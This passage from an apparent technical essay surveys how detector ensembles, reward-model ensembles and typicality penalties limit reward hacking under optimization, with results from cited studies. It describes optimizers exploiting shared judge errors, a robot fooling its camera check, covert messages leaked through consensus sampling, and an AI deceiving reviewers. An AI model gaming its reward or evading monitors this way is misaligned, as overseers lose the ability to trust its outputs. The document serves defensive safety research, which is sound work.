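Combining detectors can help much more if they make different mistakes. Suppose a search considers ten million bad options, and three detectors each wrongly pass 1% of them.

| How the errors are related | Share that passes all three | Number that passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | One in a million | 10 |
| Independent in every pair, but an option that fools two always fools the third | One in 10,000 | 1,000 |
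| One bad option in 1,000 fools all three, and other errors are independent | One in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Fully shared | One in 100 | 100,000 |

Even if the detectors' errors are independent, about ten bad options get past all of them, and the optimizer will choose one if it outscores every good option. Independence protects better when the search is smaller. Among 10,000 bad options, there is about a 1% chance that any get past three detectors with independent errors, while about 100 get past detectors with fully shared errors.

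A small correlation between the failures of two checks can remove most of the benefit of combining them. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) gives the probability that both fail together as the product of their failure rates plus the covariance of the failures. If two detectors each pass 1% of bad options, a correlation of 0.1 raises the joint failure rate from 0.01% to 0.109%, about 11 times as high.

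Testing the detectors in pairs is not enough, as the second row of the table shows. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proved that pairwise correlations can't determine how often three or more models all fail together. Designers have to measure how often this happens directly, which takes many examples when such failures are rare.

Detectors can also fail together because they receive the same bad information, as three excellent detectors would if they all used the same blocked camera. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) examines a rule that requires two of three reviewers to agree. On unsafe tasks, the rule failed between 0.2% and 1.3% of the time, depending on the type of task. When the reviewers shared a fault, such as a false observation or a broken tool, it failed between 82% and 99.6% of the time. After a false observation, the reviewers' errors were nearly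 independent, but each reviewer was wrong more than 90% of the time.

### Ensembles of reward models

Much of the experimental evidence on shared errors comes from reward models. These models score quality instead of typicality, but an optimizer can exploit their shared errors in the same way.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained ensembles of five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. A much larger reward model supplied the training labels and served as the measure of true value. In some runs, they made 25% of the labels wrong to imitate human disagreement.

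"Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization" compares three ways to combine the scores of five reward models: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. With best-of-N and up to 12,500 samples, the lowest score and the penalized average prevented true value from falling as N grew. The plain average didn't prevent this when the labels were noisy. All three beat single reward models, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. In reinforcement learning, the lowest score and the penalized average prevented a fall only when combined with a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

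This design favours ensembles. The same model supplied the labels and defined true value, so the labels could contain random errors but not systematic ones.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preferences for two of their three tasks and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They pretrained a language model five times with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. The 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of the same 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time.

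The researchers then used reward models to select summaries and compared them with summaries from the starting model. The selected summary won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble of models from one pretraining run, and 90% with an ensemble of models from different pretraining runs. The researchers scored these comparisons with a larger reward model trained on the same data, which may have shared some of the smaller models' errors.

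Even the more diverse ensembles had weaknesses that every member shared. Eisenstein and colleagues found five after reinforcement learning:

- A chatbot formatted about half of its answers as lists, compared with about 8% in the human preference data.
- Summaries doubled in length.
- The longest passage that a summary shared with its source also doubled.
- Models that they trained for factual accuracy wrote much shorter summaries.
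- Those summaries also left out numbers.

None of these is dangerous, but they show how the optimum moves to a mistake that the ensemble's members share. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad examples, but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

Using models from different developers doesn't necessarily solve this. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a model trained on mathematics problems to raise its average score from four evaluators, which were the model itself and three fixed models from other developers. Its accuracy improved at first and then fell while the average score kept rising, just as it had with a single evaluator. The ensemble was weak because it included the model being trained, and because a high score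 from one evaluator could offset low scores from the others.

Averaging does have good theoretical support, however. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) includes a theorem on how quickly averaging reduces reward hacking when the reward models come from the same distribution, such as repeated training runs. But adding more models brings the average closer to the mean of that distribution, which still contains any error common to all the models.

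### What disagreement can't reveal

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, express this limit with a formula. If J judges' errors each have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the error of their average score has variance

σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

With a correlation of 0.5, five judges reduce the variance to 60% of a single judge's, and no number of judges can reduce it below 50%.

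They also proved that no one can detect a shared error from the judges' scores alone. Suppose every judge overstates an option's value by 5 points. The judges would give the same scores without this error if the option were worth 5 points more, so they agree just as closely in both cases. The designers need outside evidence about true value to detect the error.

Experiments with language models as judges show that shared errors are common. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Compared with the majority view of 100 people, all nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The nine agreed unanimously on 319 items, and 29 of those verdicts were wrong. A system that consulted people only when the judges disagreed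 would have missed all 29. (Some of these items may simply be ambiguous, since Kohli deliberately included ones on which people disagreed.)

More accurate judges may be less independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two answers was better and calculated how many independent judges would give an average as precise as the models' average. The table gives their results on the same 400 pairs.

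| Judges | Number | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five small open-weight models, each with two prompts | 10 | 3.75 | 60.3% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 6 | 1.88 | 90.0% |
| All six and the five small models | 11 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

GPT, Claude and Grok come from different companies, yet they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Adding the small models doubled the effective number of independent judges, but the larger group's vote was less accurate than the vote of the best three. Independence is useful only if a judge is also reasonably accurate, since a judge that guesses at random is perfectly independent.

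Letting any detector veto an option is also stricter than taking a majority vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so requiring all 15 to agree could have let through a wrong answer on at most 1.6%. It would also have rejected the right answer whenever any model got the question wrong.

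Models can all get the same question wrong more often than designers expect. Chen found that 67 models all failed on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, compared with the 2.3% predicted from their pairwise correlations. Those were ordinary test questions. An optimizer that benefits from shared mistakes will search for them, so it may find them much more often.

### Agreement on probabilities

Consensus sampling compares the models' probabilities instead of their verdicts. With up to R attempts, it limits the chance of a bad output to R times the average chance that the s safest models produce one.

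This protects against a bad minority, but it doesn't multiply small risks together. If each of three models produces something dangerous once in a million tries, the limit on the risk is R in a million, not one in 10^18. If an optimizer picks the highest-scoring of N such outputs, the limit rises to N × R in a million.

The price is abstention. Let Z be the sum, over all outputs, of the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models assign. Each attempt succeeds with probability Z, so the chance of getting no answer is

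(1 − Z)^R

Kalai and colleagues give an example of three models, two of them safe, in which the safe models' distributions overlap by 0.2. Z is then at least 0.1, so the chance of no answer is at most 90% after one attempt, 35% after 10 and 1% after 44. But with 44 attempts, the risk can be up to 44 times that of the safe models.

The guarantee covers one prompt at a time. An unsafe model can influence an answer by at most log₂(R + 1) bits, which is about 2.3 bits when R is 4. Over 1,000 answers, that could add up to about 2,300 bits, enough for a short hidden message.

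*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) criticizes the frequent abstentions and proposes a version that always answers. If every attempt fails, it returns one of the outputs it rejected. The argument for its safety relies on R being large enough to make this rare. If Z is 0.001 and R is 10, all the attempts fail together 99% of the time, and the original bound no longer applies. Abstaining and asking a person seems safer where the models hardly overlap.

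### How many cases reach people

An Arbital entry proposes flagging unusual steps, and unusual results that the system expects to produce, for a person to check. According to the entry, this has the usual problems of relying on users to check.

Suppose a system carries out 1,000 plans a day with 100 steps each, and a detector flags 1% of ordinary steps. If the flags are independent, about 63% of plans contain at least one flagged step. Reviewers receive about 1,000 flagged steps a day. At five minutes each, these take 83 hours to review, which is full-time work for more than ten people. If one step in 100,000 is dangerous and the detector always flags it, reviewers see one dangerous step a day among about 1,000 harmless ones. A stricter detector that flags 10% of ordinary steps requires about 100 reviewers to find the same dangerous step.

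Strictness doesn't guarantee safety either, because the ball-shaped region still contains a bad high-scoring option when the detector flags half of all ordinary outcomes.

An optimizer may also trigger many more flags than ordinary behaviour does, because if it can propose anything, the plan it ranks highest will usually be unusual. Reviewers may then have to examine nearly everything it proposes. Arbital distinguishes a system that plans freely and then reports the unusual steps from one that searches for a plan with few of them. The second approach makes referral manageable, because the system proposes an unusual step only when it has no good ordinary alternative.

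Referring flagged options to reviewers permits more options than rejecting them outright, because the system can choose anything that either the detector or a reviewer accepts. This can recover some of the good options that a strict threshold excludes, such as a brilliant move in Go. But it also lets in any bad options that reviewers approve by mistake, and the optimizer may find one that scores higher than anything the detector would have passed.

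Reviewers who see only flagged cases can't learn which bad steps the detector accepts, so designers also need to send them a random sample of accepted steps. If the reviewers check 3,000 of these and find none bad, the designers can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 accepted steps are bad, provided the reviewers would recognize a bad one.

### What reviewers can see

A reviewer can often recognize a bad step, such as buying castor beans for a burrito, from its description or from a record of how the system made something. A reviewer who sees 1,000 ordinary burritos one at a time will find it much harder to notice that together they encode a message.

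Some harms are invisible to human reviewers. In Kalai and colleagues' experiment with hidden credit card numbers, a decoder recovered the full number from all 150 altered images. The images looked ordinary, so a person would have had no reason to reject them. Consensus sampling could exclude them because the other models assigned them very low probabilities.

Reviewers may also rely on the same sensors as the detector. Christiano recounted a case he had heard from the robotics researcher Chelsea Finn. As he remembered it, researchers demonstrated how to put a block into a slot, trained a robot to recognize success, and then trained it to produce outcomes it recognized as success. The robot held the block far from the slot, but positioned so that it looked inserted on camera. He thought that adding data on the robot's joint positions had fixed the problem. A reviewer watching the same camera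 images might have been fooled too, but the joint positions provided a check with different errors.

### A concept or a judge

Christiano defines a burrito as whatever a judging process would accept given enough time. This definition avoids relying on a machine to generalize the concept as people intended, but it requires a judging process that people can actually run, and the machine has to predict the judge's verdicts.

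The difference matters when the system proposes something unfamiliar, such as a burrito with a new preservative. The examples may not settle whether accepting it would be a mistake if the designers rely on the intended concept. If they have defined burritos by a judge, they can run the judge and add its verdict to the training examples. The purpose of referral is then to correct the detector where it predicts the judge badly.

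But if the judge accepts a poisoned burrito, it counts as a burrito under the definition. The optimizer can therefore exploit the judge's mistakes instead of the detector's. Yudkowsky worried about an AI that models how people classify burritos and then presents a strange object whose appearance makes them certain it is a burrito.

Christiano thought the judge had several advantages because it could evaluate the steps of a plan before the system took them, examine the producer's computation and training, and change the training to make that computation easier to understand. He acknowledged that the producer might still devise a deception that a more capable judge did not anticipate.

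His proposal to inspect only one burrito in a hundred can work as a training method, because a producer that often makes bad burritos will lose reward. It offers little protection against a single disaster, since one poisoned burrito would escape inspection 99% of the time. The judge has to approve in advance each step that could do irreversible harm.

Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how much testing could show. Christiano thought experiments could settle which parts of the problem a machine could learn. Yudkowsky feared that the answer might come too late, since a simple system could appear to have learned the concept perfectly only because its test cases closely resembled its training examples.

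## Test the restriction as optimization grows stronger

Designers can keep the restriction fixed, strengthen the search in stages, and measure both the proxy score and the true value of whatever the search picks. This is a better test than trying ordinary cases, from which designers learn little about what a strong search will find. They need a trustworthy measure of true value, but they can use one that is too slow or expensive to optimize directly, such as expert judgment or a laboratory experiment.

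The table applies this test to the 100-feature example, where the proxy is accurate only up to 4 and the ball-shaped region contains 99% of ordinary outcomes.

| Search within the permitted region | Average proxy score | Average true value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One random draw | 0 | 0 |
| Best of 100 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Best of 1,000 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Best of 10,000 | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| Best of 100,000 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
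| Best of a million | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| Following the slope of the proxy | 11.65 | −3.65 |

True value rises with the proxy at first, then falls because the search has reached options whose value the proxy overstates. A rising or flat curve shows only that the search hasn't reached enough bad options to matter within the range tested. A tester who stopped at 10,000 draws would see no fall and might wrongly conclude that the restriction works. The last row shows that the kind of search matters as well as its strength.

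### The original curves

The best-known curves of this kind come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human judgments would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of the labels to train smaller reward models as proxies. They then optimized a language model's answers against each proxy and scored the results with the large model.

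Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. Two formulas fit the true score, measured from its starting level:

best-of-N: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. For best-of-N, the true score peaks when d is α/(2β) and returns to its starting level when d is α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. The divergence for best-of-N is log N − (N − 1)/N. If the peak came at 4 nats, or about 147 samples, the true score wouldn't return to its starting level until 16 nats, or about 24 million samples. The true score can therefore fall so slowly that a short test misses most of the decline.

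The researchers chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data reduced the harm from optimizing too hard. Enlarging the language model from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters hardly changed the divergence at which the true score peaked.

Testers don't need to repeat the experiment for every N. They can draw one pool of M answers, rank them by proxy score from 1 (lowest) to M, and work out how often each would win in a random subset of N. For the answer ranked i, that probability is

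C(i − 1, N − 1) / C(M, N)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Averaging true value with these weights gives the whole curve from a single pool, although the end of the curve, where N is close to M, depends on just a few answers.

Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N for a similar amount of optimization. The two methods looked more alike when plotted against the proxy score, so a tester comparing different kinds of search should plot results against proxy score as well as KL divergence.

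"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" found that a KL penalty did not raise the true score at any given divergence in its experiments. The penalty worked like stopping the training early, though the paper notes that this may depend on the training settings. The finding suggests that a restriction should have to achieve a higher true value than an unrestricted search does at its peak. Otherwise designers could do as well by searching less, provided they knew when to stop.

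In these experiments, the same model labeled the proxies' training data and later evaluated the proxies, so the curves don't measure any difference between the labels and what people want. The models were also too weak to manipulate their proxies deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warn that the formulas may not hold for models that can.

### One peak or several

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) defines the hacking threshold as the point where true reward starts to fall. It lists four possible curves, in which true reward keeps rising, keeps falling, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises.

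True reward can also rise again after a peak and a decline, so a tester who sees a peak can't conclude that true reward only declines after it. The theorem behind the list omits this possibility because it is stated too broadly, for any true reward that is bounded and never negative. Suppose answers between the 60th and 90th percentiles of proxy score are correct, those between the 90th and 99.9th are wrong, the top 0.1% are correct, and everything below the 60th is wrong. Best-of-4 is then right about 53% of the time, best-of-50 about 5% and best-of-5,000 about 99%, so the curve rises, falls and rises again. For best-of-N, the list is complete if true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy score increases. Testers can't usually assume this, so they should test up to the strength they plan to use instead of extrapolating from one peak.

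HedgeTune, the researchers' method for finding the threshold, is still useful. It takes a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores and calculates the N at which average true reward stops improving. It can also tune a softer rule that picks one of N candidates at random, with higher-scoring candidates more likely to be picked. In one experiment, the researchers reversed the relationship between the proxy and the true reward for the top 5% of 60,000 answers. From about 50 samples on, the tuned soft rule earned about 10% more true reward than best-of-N.

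HedgeTune requires true scores, and the threshold it finds applies only to options like those in its sample. Testers also need a separate set of answers to check that N is safe, because the answers the designers used to choose N aren't independent evidence.

### Caution

In April 2026, Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, ran the most direct test so far of a typicality detector under increasing selection. Their method, caution, is a version of the prediction-error detectors described earlier:

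1. Freeze the reward model and take the activity at its tenth layer as a target.
2. Train a second, simpler network to predict that target for ordinary answers, which the language model writes to the training questions of a school mathematics test called GSM8K.
3. Treat the second network's squared error on a new answer as a measure of how atypical the answer is.
4. Put this error and the reward on a common scale, subtract a multiple of the error from the reward, and pick the answer with the highest result.

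The language model was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and the reward model was OASST, a small open model. For each question, the researchers drew between 1 and 512 answers and checked whether the selected one was correct. Besides GSM8K, they used MATH-500, which has harder math problems, and BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks. They did not retrain the detector for either of these two benchmarks. The table gives the highest accuracy reached at any number of samples, followed by the accuracy at 512.

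| Questions | Reward alone | Reward with caution | Typicality alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 81.3%, then 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 13.6%, then 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3%, then 1.7% | 18.5%, then 11.0% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

At 512 samples, caution raises accuracy on all three benchmarks, including by 9.6 points on GSM8K and 9.3 on BIG-Bench Hard. The gains are smaller when the peaks are compared. Caution's best result beats the best unrestricted result by 3.3 points on GSM8K but by only about 1 point on the other two, where each figure has a margin of error of up to a point. So on the harder questions, designers could have got almost the same accuracy from the reward alone by drawing fewer samples. But to find the right number, they would have needed correct answers, which caution does not require.

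Much of the benefit seems to come from catching badly formatted answers. The prompt required the final number in a particular format. The reward model ranked one long, wrong answer that lacked this format first out of 1,000, and caution moved it down to 996th. A short, correct answer in the right format rose from 976th to first. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that, on easier problems, typicality alone helps by filtering out answers in the wrong format. A tester should therefore compare any learned detector with a simple format check, which takes almost no compute.

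In the same experiments, accuracy depended on how heavily typicality was weighted and which features the detector used. With the weight on typicality at 0.2, accuracy on GSM8K at 512 samples was 72.5%, barely above the 71.2% for the reward alone. It rose to 80.2% at a weight of 0.6 and 81.0% at 0.8. When the researchers replaced the reward model's features with those of a random network, no weight gave more than 74.9%.

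The more accurate predictors were worse detectors. The most accurate versions, with an error of about 0.13, reached 78.4% to 80.2% at 512 samples, while simpler versions with errors of 0.24 to 0.28 reached 81.3% to 82.2%. The likely reason is that the more accurate predictors also did well on unfamiliar answers.

### Why accuracy still falls

On BIG-Bench Hard, accuracy with caution still fell from a peak of 18.5% to 11.0% as the number of samples grew. The relocation argument predicts this kind of result. Subtracting a penalty creates a new score with its own highest-scoring answers, and an answer can still be selected if its reward is high enough to outweigh the penalty. Searching through more samples turns up more of these answers.

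Typicality alone lost less than a point, so the fall came mostly from the reward model. Yu and colleagues think it had learned misleading signs of quality that dominated its judgments on unfamiliar tasks. Caution cut the fall from 15.6 points to 7.5, which also gives some support to the replies to the relocation argument. A detector trained on questions from BIG-Bench Hard might have cut it further.

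Selecting by typicality alone, without the proxy, worked best on these questions. With a single sample, every method returns the same random answer, so a random answer's accuracy is at most the reward model's peak of 17.3%. Typicality alone therefore beat a random answer by at least about 5 points. This can happen when ordinary answers are right more often than strange ones, but a system that selects only for ordinariness has no way to favor an excellent answer.

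Even on GSM8K, the score fell slightly, from 82.6% to 81.1%, although Yu and colleagues describe the improvement as monotonic. The drop is too small to be alarming. A run with many more samples would show whether it continues.

Choosing the best of 512 samples is weak optimization. It makes any answer at most 512 times as likely as before, and the KL divergence from the language model is only about 5.2 nats. KL divergence is a poor way to compare different methods, but best-of-N would need about 1.3 billion samples to reach the 20 nats that the silent teacher had in the Mixtral experiment.

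Training against the combined score would also search differently from best-of-N, which only chooses among answers the model already writes. A model rewarded for low prediction error could learn which features make an answer look familiar and add them to wrong answers. The experiment therefore shows that caution withstands a few hundred random attempts fairly well on familiar questions, but it doesn't test caution against an optimizer that learns from it.

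The theory that accompanies the experiment doesn't fill this gap, because it assumes that the reward model is exactly right along the directions in which typical answers vary and wrong only along others. Under that assumption, penalizing unusual directions removes the error. In the 100-feature example, the proxy goes wrong along the feature it rewards, at values the detector permits, so the theorem wouldn't apply.

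### A guarantee for any number of samples

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, wanted a selection rule whose guarantee would not weaken as N grows. Part of their bound for best-of-N does weaken. Let ε² be the proxy's mean squared error on ordinary answers. One term in the bound on how far best-of-N falls short of a chosen comparison policy is, up to a constant factor,

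√(N × ε²)

With ε at 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, this is 0.1 for 100 samples and 0.9 for 8,192. They also constructed cases in which the loss does grow at about this rate.

Their alternative, inference-time pessimism, draws answers from a distribution very close to the chi-squared solution described earlier. It works as follows.

1. Draw N answers and score them with the proxy.
2. Find the threshold λ at which the average of max(0, (score − λ)/β) over those answers is 1. The designers choose β, and a larger β means more caution.
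3. Consider answers one at a time. Accept each with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds λ, and stop at the first acceptance.

In the exact version of this distribution, no answer becomes more than 1 + R/β times as likely, where R is the range of the proxy. This limit is the same whether the designers draw 1,000 samples or a billion, because more samples only bring the method closer to the exact distribution.

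Now take any comparison policy, and let C be 1 plus its chi-squared divergence from the base model. Once N is large enough, the method falls short of that policy by at most a constant times

√(C × ε²) + βC + ε²/β

None of these terms grows with N, but the true-value curve may still fall. Huang and colleagues note that if the method starts out doing better than its guarantee, it may get worse as N grows, but not worse than the bound. To choose the best β, the designers would also have to know ε and C.

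The researchers compared the two methods with 8,192 samples, using the language model Phi-3-Mini and the best β for each task. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions, here in mathematics and chemistry. The figures are percentage changes in accuracy from the model's own answers.

| Questions and reward model | Best-of-8,192 | Inference-time pessimism |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K, smallest | −5.6% | +0.9% |
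| GSM8K, largest | +13.1% | +12.4% |
| MMLU, smallest | −5.6% | −0.7% |
| MMLU, largest | +16.2% | +21.1% |
| MATH, smallest | +3.3% | +3.4% |
| MATH, largest | +21.7% | +26.7% |

The method prevents the clearest loss, which came from a weak reward model, but many of the other differences are within the margin of error. Yu and colleagues consider it too conservative because it treats strange answers alike whether or not the reward model is likely to misjudge them. Caution targets individual answers and often does better in practice. But it still takes the maximum of a score, so the largest possible increase in an answer's probability keeps rising with N. That risk seems acceptable when the worst outcome is a wrong sum, but the first method's fixed limit is more valuable when one answer could do serious harm.

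### Designs with a measurable value

Engineering problems give a more objective test, because researchers can sometimes build or simulate the chosen design. *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) studies optimization using only a fixed set of past designs and their scores. The usual approach fits a model to those data, then changes a design step by step to raise its predicted score. This search easily finds designs that the model overrates.

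The method trains the model against the optimizer that will later use it. During training, it takes 50 steps from past designs toward higher predicted scores, then lowers the model's predictions for the designs it reaches and raises them for the past designs. After training, the optimizer takes the same number of steps using the finished model. Under several assumptions, the model does not, on average, overestimate the scores of the designs the optimizer reaches this way.

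One task was to design the body of a simulated four-legged robot. The best past design scored 0.565, but optimizing against an ordinary model's predictions gave a design that scored only 0.293. Using the lowest prediction from an ensemble raised the score to 0.479, still below the best past design. Only the conservative method beat the best past design in all seven tasks. On a DNA design task, though, the ordinary model scored slightly higher than the conservative method, 0.977 against 0.945, with overlapping margins of error.

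Trabucco and colleagues also plotted the true score against the number of steps. The conservative model's designs kept their quality better as the steps increased. But the theoretical guarantee covers only as many steps as the training used, so a longer search could reach designs whose predicted scores were not lowered in training.

Two features of the evaluation make these results look stronger than they are. Each method proposed 128 designs, and the main results report only the best of them, so the other 127 could be useless without affecting the score. This measure suits a laboratory that can test every proposal, but not a system that acts on its first choice. In three of the seven tasks, another learned model supplied the scores treated as true.

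Drug design has the same problem with proxies. *In Search of Beautiful Molecules* describes programs that raise a molecule's docking score, an estimate of how well it binds to a protein, by adding long, flexible chains. The chains increase contact with the protein but can make the molecule harder to synthesize and less able to cross membranes.

Yoshizawa, Ishida and colleagues (2025), in *A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design*, restricted such a program to molecules resembling ones with known properties. They wanted drugs that would block EGFR, a protein that some cancer drugs target, resist breakdown in the body, and cross membranes. A separate model predicted each property. A new molecule received no reward unless it was similar enough to at least one molecule in each model's training data. They measured similarity as the number of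 structural features two molecules share, divided by the number present in at least one of them.

Without the restriction, the predicted properties improved, but the molecules became very different from anything in the data. With it, many designs contained a structure typical of known EGFR drugs. The program produced gefitinib, an approved drug, after the researchers had removed the approved drugs from the property models' training data. However, the molecule generator had learned from a separate collection of 224,153 molecules, which may have included gefitinib. In another run, they removed 777 molecules that were similar across the datasets, and the program recreated some that laboratories had already found to be potent.

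These rediscoveries show that the permitted region contains good molecules beyond the training data, but the evidence that the highest-scoring new designs are good comes only from the same models that scored them. To estimate the exploitable margin, chemists would have to make and test a sample of those designs.

Yoshizawa and colleagues point out that the allowed region can contain activity cliffs, where a small change in structure greatly changes a molecule's effect, so similarity gives false confidence. Their program also sets the similarity thresholds by searching for a good combination of strictness and predicted reward. This search could loosen the restriction where the predictions are most inflated, so a tester should fix the thresholds before the test.

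### What to record

Before the test, the tester should write down the restriction, its threshold or penalty weight, and the strongest search the finished system could run. The true-value measurements should be ones that nobody used to tune the system. At each search strength, the tester should then record:

- the average proxy score and average true value of the selected options;
- the worst true values, and the number of serious failures;
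- how often the restriction rejects everything;
- the same results for an unrestricted search, a random ordinary option and the most typical option.

Averages alone can miss rare but disastrous outputs. Suppose a language model gives a dangerous answer once in a million tries and the proxy ranks that answer above all others. Best-of-512 would return it about 512 times in a million, but a test with 1,000 questions would have only about a 40% chance of revealing it. Testers can look for such cases more efficiently by examining the highest-scoring options in a large pool, including options too rare to affect the average.

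The test should also change the kind of search. For a language model, this means training a copy against the full score, including the typicality penalty, and measuring true value as training continues. For a design problem, it means taking more steps than the detector's own training used. If true value stays flat under sampling but falls under training, the training result is the relevant one for any system that will learn from the detector.

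A fall in true value within the planned range of search should count against the restriction, even if the result is still better than with no restriction. Doing worse than a random ordinary option is more serious, because the designers could have done better without searching. If the restricted search never beats the best unrestricted result, its only advantage is that the designers don't have to know when to stop. If a format check or typicality alone does as well, they have no reason to keep the more complicated system.

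If the curve doesn't fall, the test supports using the restriction only with the kind of search tested, and only up to the strength tested. A restriction that held for 512 samples needs another test before anyone uses it with 50,000 samples or with a model trained against it.
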